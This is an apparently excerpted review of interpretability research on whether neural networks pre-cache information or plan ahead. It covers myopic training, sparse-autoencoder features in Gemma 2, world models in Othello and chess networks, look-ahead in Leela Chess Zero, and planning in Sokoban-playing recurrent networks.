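Using the same hidden state for the current prediction and later ones may make the two uses interfere with each other. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the architecture instead of the gradient. It inserts an extra token after every text token. The model makes its prediction at the extra token, which later positions can read only for the next 64 steps. The text tokens stay readable throughout, so their hidden states can specialize in storing information for later.

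Monea and colleagues trained base models of five sizes from scratch, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters. They used 20 billion tokens of educational web text, with up to 4,096 tokens of context. The new design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size, by 0.042 for the smallest and 0.068 for the largest. They expect the advantage to keep growing in larger models.

Their control experiment suggests a more limited conclusion. The new design does up to twice as much computation per token in training, so they also trained a version that had the same extra step but used one position for both jobs. That version also outperformed the standard transformer, by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separating the jobs added a further advantage of about 0.02 at all five sizes, so the growth in the new design's advantage with model size seems to come from the extra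 computation.

That leaves a small but steady penalty for using one hidden state for both purposes. It is similar to the local myopia bonus of 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the two figures measure different things on different text, so the match may be a coincidence. Monea and colleagues also measured the gradient that reaches a position from losses up to 512 tokens later, relative to the gradient from its own loss. At every distance, this ratio was higher for the ordinary tokens in the new design than for the tokens of a standard transformer, and lower for the extra tokens. So the network divided the work as they intended. They did not train any model myopically, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a standard transformer of this size would perform if it stopped preparing for later tokens.

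### A third source of features

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs do not quite exhaust the ways in which a network can come to compute something it has no immediate use for. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, choose one hidden state, at a given position and layer, and divide the whole training signal into three parts according to how it relates to that state:

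- The *direct* part comes from the loss on the very next token and passes through the chosen state.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from losses on later tokens and also passes through the chosen state, by way of attention.
- The *shared* part doesn't pass through the chosen state at all.

The shared part matters because the network uses the same weights at every position. Suppose tracking whether a quotation is still open helps the model at the end of a sentence, where it may need to close the quotation. The weights that learn to do this will also do it in the middle of the sentence, where it makes no difference to the next word and training has not rewarded the model for preparing. Myopic training removes the pre-cached part but leaves the shared part, so even a myopic model can contain features that look like preparation.

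Rofin and colleagues tried the division on two small tasks for two-layer transformers. In both, the network reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and then has to output one of them. In the easier task, the answer is the most frequent token, and both normal and myopic models learned this. In the harder task, it is the token that most often came right after "A". The natural solution is for the first layer to mark each random token that follows an "A" and for the second layer to collect the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next random token, so only the losses on later tokens train the network to make it. On this task, normal models were right 99% of the time at the first token after the random ones, and myopic models 76%.

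In ordinary text, the previous word almost always helps to predict the next one, so recording it helps even a myopic model. This may be why the myopic GPT-2 lost so little performance. The same division helps explain why networks trained on the board game Othello represent some squares better than others.

### Why the gap was larger on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained small base models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Normal training gave an average loss of 2.53 and myopic training 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is six times the gap that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-2.

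| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 12 layers, width 768 | 4 layers, width 128 |
| Text | Web passages | Children's stories |
| Passage length | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Training | About 9,000 updates | 1,000 updates |
| Normal loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Size alone does not explain the difference, since the smaller Pythia models had smaller gaps. Passage length was the same, but several other differences could matter.

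The most important difference may be where the studies block the gradient. A transformer multiplies each earlier hidden state by two sets of weights to compute its key and the value that later positions read from it. Wu and colleagues block the gradient at the hidden state, before this multiplication, so later losses still train the key and value weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after computing the keys and values. If their code does this, those weights learn only from positions that attend to themselves, and the network gets much less training in looking things up in earlier text. Some of the 0.76 would then measure poorer attention rather than preparation.

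Depth is another possible explanation. A myopic model has to compute at the current position whatever earlier positions haven't prepared, and it can do less of this with four layers than with twelve. Training was also short. The myopic models were behind from very early on, but a gap after 1,000 updates may partly reflect slower learning, whereas the myopia gap is defined by the best model each method can reach. Finally, the text differs. Short stories keep returning to the same few characters, and finding what followed an earlier mention of a name usually takes two steps of attention, as in the task with "A". *Internal Planning in Language Models* also found that how far ahead a model's computations reach depends on the task.

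Neither research group trained the same network on both kinds of text or compared the two ways of blocking the gradient, so the size of each effect is unknown. The 0.76 is therefore weak evidence that language models in general depend heavily on pre-caching.

The stories experiment is more useful for showing which features need preparation. Rofin and colleagues trained probes for each word's part of speech, its grammatical role, and how far into the original story the passage was. The probes for grammar worked about equally well on normal and myopic models. To find out where each feature came from, the researchers retrained the normal model with the same data and starting weights, and measured how far each part of the gradient moved the feature toward its final form at each update. For the grammatical features, the direct part contributed more than the pre-cached part in every layer. For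 the position in the story, the pre-cached part contributed more in the two middle layers. Simple grammar apparently needs no preparation in a model this small, but tracking the position in the story may.

### Which features in Gemma 2 act on later tokens

Repeating the training of a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a base model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used an estimate that needs only the finished model. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, removed one feature at a time at the token where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the following tokens. For a feature w,

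Q(w) = total change in the later predictions ÷ change in the next prediction

The researchers measured change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by 0.10 in total, Q is 5. A high Q suggests that a feature is pre-cached, and a low Q suggests that it is direct. The test text ran for ten tokens after the removal. The researchers excluded features whose removal had little effect anywhere, leaving 14,565.

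The highest Q value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for programming terms used in defining classes and methods. Among the lowest were 0.011, for a feature representing the article "An", and 0.002, for one representing HTML and CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. Rofin and colleagues had a language model use the features' automatically generated descriptions to separate those related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure from all others. Features related to these subjects were more common at both ends of the range, so they tended to act either almost entirely on later tokens or almost entirely on the next one. When the researchers steered the model with high-Q features, it wrote more code and punctuation than average. They found no such effect for low-Q features.

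A very high Q may reflect where a feature is active as much as its purpose. If the next token is nearly certain, as it often is in code, removing any feature will barely change the prediction. The denominator is then close to zero, so even a modest effect on later tokens gives a huge ratio. Rofin and colleagues also point out that Q describes the finished model and can't show which part of the gradient produced a feature earlier in training.

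### Does the Gemma result rule out planning?

If later words are decodable because of pre-caching, features with a high Q should be especially useful for decoding them. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps, much like one of Pal and colleagues' linear probes, to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from the hidden state at layer 15. They then measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps relied on most, and compared this alignment with Q.

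The correlation was negative at every distance, meaning that features that act mostly on later tokens contributed less to look-ahead than features that act on the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and conclude that look-ahead arises because different positions need similar features, not because of implicit planning.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported for this kind of look-ahead. In ordinary text, the information about later words that a linear map can recover seems to come mainly from features that also help predict the next word, such as the subject of a passage. This fits the modest performance of the linear probes on GPT-J.

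The second half does not follow, because pre-caching and planning are different. The network in the sine task pre-caches without planning any particular output, since it stores a number that it will probably never use. Planning can also happen without pre-caching, as when a model represents *accountant* to choose the article before it. Removing that representation would change the next prediction, so it could have a low Q and count as a direct feature. If features like this produced look-ahead, they would lower the correlation and so count as evidence against planning in the test.

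The test also averages over thousands of features and over ordinary text, so a few features that represent specific later words, active only in rhymes or in the sentence about the accountant, would hardly affect the correlation or the linear maps. The ten-token window could miss plans for words further away, and the experiment covers one layer of one fairly small model. A direct test of planning would require finding a feature that represents a particular later word, removing it, and checking whether both that word and the words before it change. Steering experiments do suggest planning in at least one setting. Maar et al. report in *What's the Plan?* that in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, steering at the end of one line of verse changes both the rhyme in the next line and the words that lead up to it.

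## Othello-playing networks and the state of the board

It is hard to judge what a network has worked out from ordinary text, because nobody can write down the complete situation behind a web page or a children's story. In a board game, a short program can compute the complete situation from the list of moves. Researchers have therefore trained transformers on lists of moves and searched their hidden states for the position on the board. An internal representation of the situation that produces the text is called a *world model*. These networks were trained the way a base model is, with no reward for winning.

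### Legal moves from lists of squares

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs change colour, and a move that traps nothing is illegal. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and the vocabulary had one token for each of the 60 remaining squares.

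The network received only the squares played, in order. Nothing in the input indicated which player had moved, that the squares form a grid, or that discs change colour. Late in a game, a disc may have changed colour several times, and its current colour depends on the whole order of play.

Li and colleagues trained one eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on 80% of a set of about 140,000 championship games. On games it had not seen, the random-game network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

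To check for memorization, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening squares, removed every game that started there (a quarter of all possible games), and trained a network on 20 million of the rest. In tests on games with all four openings, the network's top move was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so training may have included some positions from the removed games, but not their sequences of moves.

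### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the hidden state after a given move. The nonlinear probes were small networks with one hidden layer. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the model's layers. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
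|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe had the same capacity in all three rows, so it cannot have computed the board by itself from the raw moves. Training made the board much easier to decode from the network's activations.

To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the hidden state at the last move until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment in each layer from the fourth onward, because later layers would otherwise bring back information from before the edit. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones that were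 missing, so each mistake counted twice.

Across 1,000 positions, the edited network's predictions averaged 0.12 wrong moves per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions scored against the same edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, the target board could not be reached by legal play, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No list of legal moves leads to those boards, so the network could not have learned the right answers as associations between lists and next moves.

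### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to label pieces as black or white rather than as the current player's or the opponent's. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same random-game network to label each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that used black and white. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%.

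Storing discs as "mine" and "yours" lets the network use one procedure for finding legal moves, because the rules are the same for both players. This coding also explains the earlier failure. If one direction in the hidden state stands for "mine", it marks black discs at Black's turns and white discs at White's. A linear probe for "black" that works at every turn would have to read that direction with opposite signs depending on whose turn it is, which no single set of weights can do.

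Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board simply by adding the "mine" direction to the hidden state to change a disc's owner, or the "empty" direction to remove the disc. The average error count was 0.10 for changing an owner and 0.02 for removing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the edit.

Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. After attention in the first layer, the network has almost all the information about which squares are empty, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A linear probe can also detect which discs the last move flipped. The network could update the board one move at a time, but Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take as many layers as there are moves, and the network has only eight.

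Even in Othello, a network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained smaller versions of the Othello network. A linear probe read the board from the first layer of a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of larger ones, but when they edited this representation of the board, they found that the one-layer network did not use it to choose moves. A network with four layers and one attention head gave results similar to those of the full-sized network.

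### Chess games between people

Nanda and colleagues' methods worked poorly on the network trained on human Othello games. Either networks learn the board less well from human games, or there were too few games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected there were too few and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The games were written in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with each character as one token.

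The larger of his two networks, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which he rates at about 1,300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Memorized games cannot explain this, since by the tenth turn none of the 100 games in a sample matched any game in the training data.

Linear probes identified the content of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then took positions where the network was about to move a certain piece and subtracted that piece's direction from the hidden states. After the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, mostly because the network still moved that piece. Removing one pawn also made the representation of other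 pawns less distinct.

Unlike random games, human games have players of different strengths, and a network that represents their strength can predict their moves better. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. He then steered the network using the difference between its average hidden states in strong and weak players' games. When games began after 20 random moves, steering toward strength raised the larger network's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, it raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while steering toward weakness cut it to 11.9%.

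Karvonen argues that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. His skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low skill. A system trying to win would play its best moves from any position, but this network played below its ability, as accurate prediction of weak players requires. Steering could partly restore that ability.

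### Where the board breaks down

Predicting legal next moves is a weak test of whether a network represents the board correctly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, it gives a valid move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has completely recovered the rules if it gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right after every sequence, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a model that is almost always right.

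They therefore compared longer continuations. For *compression*, they took two orders of play that lead to the same board and sampled up to 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The pair scored zero if any continuation contained a move that the network gave a probability below 1% after the other order. For *distinction*, they took two different boards and looked for continuations that are legal on one but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions the network makes. They also tested *detours*, sometimes replacing the network's move with a random legal one as it played out a game.

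They applied all this to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Fully legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The criticism therefore applies almost entirely to the championship network. All its games were legal when it played without interference, but only 66% were legal when the researchers changed 1% of its moves. For the random-game network, at least 96% of games were legal even when they changed half of its moves.

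The test may account for part of the championship network's low score. An accurate predictor of expert play should give some legal blunders less than 1% probability, and the recall measure counts those moves as missed. The test positions also came from random games, which are very different from championship play. Neither point explains the illegal moves after a detour. But the championship network had seen roughly 180 times fewer games than the other network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of human play from that of too little data.

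The random-game network's compression score is also limited because the test used only boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games diverge quickly, so most of these boards probably came from the first few moves, when there are few captures to track.

### A bias toward legal next moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained Othello networks further on a small set of games with these labels, then looked at the networks' answers on other games. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer to two games that have reached the same board, and it should often give different answers for different boards. They repeated this with many sets of labels and scored both properties, with 1 as a perfect score.

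Training on Othello games did not help the transformer in this test. It scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A network that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, respectively.

Vafa and colleagues then looked at which boards the networks confused. In all five types of network they tested, the answers for two different boards were more alike when the boards had the same legal moves. A network trained to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The researchers conclude that these networks recover enough of the board to find the next legal move, but not necessarily the rest.

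This result is compatible with a probe accuracy of 99.6% per square. If errors fell independently across the 64 squares, a probe that accurate would get the entire board right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). Hidden states also contain more than the board, such as the last move and the discs it flipped, and a network trained further on arbitrary labels may use any of this information. The quality of the networks is also somewhat uncertain, since Vafa and colleagues put the share of legal top predictions at roughly 90% in one passage and nearly 100% in another. The figure for Li and colleagues' random-game network was 99.99%.

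### One model of the board or many local rules

A more general objection is that the network may have no single procedure for working out the board. A 2024 analysis by the researcher jylin04 and colleagues, cited by Vafa and colleagues, found that an Othello network's computations amount to a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that if the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 already held discs, then B4 now belongs to the player who moved. This is right when C4 belongs to that player but can be wrong when both discs belong to the opponent. Hundreds of such rules, each covering a few squares, could correct for one another's mistakes and give the right board nearly every time.

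Nanda and colleagues had already found that the board does not explain everything the network does. They recorded the earliest layer from which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest from which they could read the correct set of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, they could sometimes read the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. By then most squares are full and any empty one is likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough to predict the legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in 1,000 end-game positions still changed its predictions correctly, with an average error count of 0.112. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

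The heuristics account is compatible with the results of the editing experiments. A rule that takes B4 and C4 as input needs the network to represent those squares, and edits to single squares change the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require. The dispute is about how the network computes the board and how reliable the result is in unusual positions. Local rules should fail on rare boards, where several misfire together, while a general procedure should not. The random-game network made a few mistakes after detours, which a perfect procedure would not, but there were too few to show which one the network uses.

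Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the world model in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, which extends the experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier work provided. Agreement between such different designs makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network. It does less to answer the objection from local rules, because models trained on the same games could also learn the same shortcuts.

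### Why the network learns some squares better than others

The training signal gives a reason for this mixture of success and fragility. Many discs have no effect on which moves are legal at a given moment. Consider a single row with Black to move, ignoring columns and diagonals:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | white | black | ? | black |

Black may play on square 1, because that traps the white disc on square 2 against the black one on square 3. The colour of the disc on square 4 does not matter for predicting whether this move is legal. Now suppose that Black plays elsewhere and turns the disc on square 2 black by a capture along its column. White may then play on square 1 only if the disc on square 4 is white, so its colour matters for the next prediction.

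Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random Othello games. They called a square useful at a given point in a game if changing the owner of its disc would change the legal moves. Linear probes read the useful squares better than the useless ones, and the difference grew with depth. The researchers then used their division of the training signal into direct, pre-cached and shared parts to measure how much each part had pushed the network toward representing the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means that the signal pushed the network toward representing the squares, and the sizes are meaningful only relative to one another.

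| Part of the training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (loss on the next move) | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached (losses on later moves) | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared (same weights at other positions) | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct signal is indistinguishable from zero, as expected if knowing them doesn't help predict the next move. The network learns them anyway because the other two parts still push it to, but the total push is weaker. This explains why probes can read almost the whole board, and why the network's board is least reliable where an error would not affect the next move. It also explains why Vafa and colleagues found that networks confuse boards with the same legal moves.

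Little of the network's board representation comes from preparation. For useless squares, the shared signal was probably several times larger than the pre-cached one. The network tracks the disc on square 4 mainly because the weights that track discs elsewhere, where they matter immediately, also run there. The measurement comes from one training run and covers only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

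### A board is not a plan

The moves played so far completely determine the board, whereas a plan concerns a move that has not been made yet. In random games, there is no winning line for the network to prepare. If ten moves are legal and equally likely, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, and considering later moves cannot lower that loss. The evidence from these networks is therefore evidence of a world model, not of planning.

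The board carries some information about the future. A network that represents the disc on square 4 can better predict which moves will be legal two turns later, and the small pre-cached signal means that training slightly rewards this. Such prediction is preparation in the sense of the third claim about look-ahead, but it applies to whatever move comes and doesn't select one. Editing a disc changes the predicted moves because it changes the present situation, much as replacing the current number changes a counter's next output, so it doesn't reveal a plan either.

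The Othello work shows that next-token training can produce more than a list of correlations between tokens. Li and colleagues tested whether language models only memorize such surface statistics. The best evidence against this comes from their edits to boards that no game can reach, because the network could still apply what it had learned about squares and discs. However, the result depends on the data. The random-game network was trained on 20 million examples of one small, exact set of rules, and ordinary text has no rules of that kind. The network trained on far fewer championship games had a patchy representation of the board and lost track of which moves were legal after one or two unfamiliar moves.

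In games between people, unlike random games, a good player often makes a move to prepare for a later one. A network could predict such a move better if it also represented the later one. Li and colleagues found a hint of this when they measured how much the representation of each square contributed to the network's top prediction. In the random-game network, almost all the contribution came from the discs that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too. The championship network may have learned some strategy, but a network can learn that corners are valuable without working out any sequence of moves. Karvonen's probes covered the present board and the players' strength, not future moves. Researchers have looked for representations of future moves in chess and puzzle networks trained to play well.

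## Future moves inside chess and puzzle networks

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. The full engine combines a network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied only the policy network, which takes a single position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass. The network still plays well without search. A Lichess bot running a slightly smaller version this way reached ratings above 2,600.

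The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board. It receives the position directly, so unlike the Othello networks, it doesn't have to reconstruct the board. Attention between squares is bidirectional, and each hidden state corresponds to a square.

### What Leela learned to predict

Leela's training data come from games that the engine plays against itself. At each turn, the search explores possible continuations, guided by a network's move probabilities and its estimate of who will win, and it returns most often to the moves that look best. Each move's share of these visits becomes its target probability, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. If the search visits a knight move 600 times, a queen move 150 times and a pawn move 50 times, the targets are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06.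 Training pushes the network's probabilities toward these targets with a cross-entropy loss, as in next-token training.

Jenner and colleagues report that the network they studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network also only imitates recorded search results. Leela's policy network therefore predicts a planner's choices. However, a second output, which estimates the result of the game, shares the same layers and learned from how the games ended.

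### Finding positions that call for look-ahead

A network can choose many good chess moves without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions where that was unlikely to work. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides. Counting each side's turn as one move, the third move is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

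They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, the full network gave each at least 50%, and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The results therefore apply to hard positions that Leela solves and that have nearly forced continuations, and don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

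### Patching the square of a later move

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, for example with one extra pawn. They chose an alteration that made Leela rate the winning move much lower but hardly affected the small network. Then they used activation patching, copying one square's hidden state at one layer from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

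At layer 10, replacing the state at the follow-up's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The control was the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target of the first move. Replacing the state there lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%. This control is strict because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

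The hidden state at h4 also contains facts about the current board, such as which pieces guard that square. If the extra pawn guards h4, patching may transfer only that fact. The experiment shows that Leela's choice on g6 depends on information stored at h4, but a learned pattern involving both squares could also produce this dependence.

### Attention heads that link moves

A different intervention deals with this objection better. Many of Leela's 360 attention heads follow the movement of one type of piece. A "rook head", for instance, attends along rows and columns. Jenner and colleagues blocked information flowing out of the follow-up move's target square, but only in heads that match the piece due to arrive there. For a rook move to h4, they blocked the rook heads from reading h4 from any square except the one where the rook currently stands. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log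 odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or a random square, had little effect. No rook stands on h4 yet, so its rook connections probably matter this much because the network is computing what a rook would do there.

A head in layer 12 also seems to carry information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the first move. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Zeroing the weight that links those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while zeroing all the other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

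The result depends on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%. When the two squares differ, most of the effects are weaker, and the single weight in the layer-12 head has less effect than the other 4,095 weights combined.

### A probe for the follow-up move

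Given the target square of the first move, a probe on Leela's hidden states identified the follow-up's target square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the high accuracy depended on Leela's training. A trained network that recorded only which squares each side attacks would be a better baseline than one that has learned nothing about chess, because a probe might guess many follow-ups from the attacked squares alone. The probe is therefore weaker evidence of look-ahead than the interventions.

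### More moves, and solutions that Leela drops

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines. Patching the target square of the fifth move also changed Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. Signs of the seventh move were faint, and Cruz thinks the network's look-ahead ends near there. The layer-12 head responded to particular arrangements of squares, such as two captures on one square followed by a move elsewhere, whether they came early or late in the line. Cruz regards this as a general mechanism that isn't tied to a fixed number of moves ahead.

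Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave each line a probability of about one half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other. This suggests that the network represents both lines and that each affects its choice. Cruz still concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

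Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela can compute a winning line and still play something else. They applied the network's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows what move it would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles selected with nearly the same filters. It also showed signs of look-ahead in the puzzles it failed. Probes decoded the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the link in the layer-12 head still lowered the winning move's probability.

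The late layers shifted toward safer moves, away from sacrifices and checks. When the researchers steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the lost puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. When they ran the training search on the lost puzzles, it made 93.1% of its visits to the winning move on average. The training objective would have favored the right answer, so the network's preference for safety is a prediction error. Sandmann and colleagues think this preference comes from habits that suit ordinary games.

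Nearly half of the lost puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. A search that had found a forced mate would play it, but in Leela, look-ahead is one influence on the move, and general habits can outweigh it.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The character can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. These networks have a hidden state for every square, which they carry forward from one move to the next, and they run their three layers three times before each move.

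The networks learned by reinforcement learning. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the reward was +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no game simulator or search program to use.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the character would next step onto it and the direction in which the character would next push a box off it, if at all. The probes did far better on the network's hidden states than on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels and could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

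Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these routes by building levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden states along the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel only at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar size.

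| Layer | Character's route: probe direction | Character's route: random | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan changed to match the long route.

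These levels were simple and made by hand. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction in which the network pushed a box in 49.3% of attempts, or 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. After they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan. Intervening with the probe for the character's movement worked only 7.1% of the time, so the plan that drives the network seems to consist mainly of box movements.

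### What extra computing steps do

A network that only recognizes familiar positions should gain little from processing the same position for longer. Guez and colleagues found that these networks solve more levels when they receive the opening position several times before acting. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a 4.7% higher success rate with six such "thinking steps", and harder levels gained more. Without the extra time, the network failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and on those levels it pushed its first box into place about four steps too early.

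Bush and colleagues decoded the network's plan during five thinking steps and found that it matched the network's later behavior better after more computation. During training, the network began to benefit from extra thinking time as its plans became decodable.

The networks also learned to gain computation time by delaying useful moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the character sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step loses 0.1 points. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. The researchers also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, and it then replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. The decoded plans improved faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere.

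A later study describes part of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual numbers in each square's hidden state stand for moving a box or the character in a given direction. The network builds routes from these numbers in several steps:

1. It marks possible moves next to boxes, the character and targets.
2. Fixed weights, which are the same for every square, extend each route by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
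3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last steps.
4. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the others.

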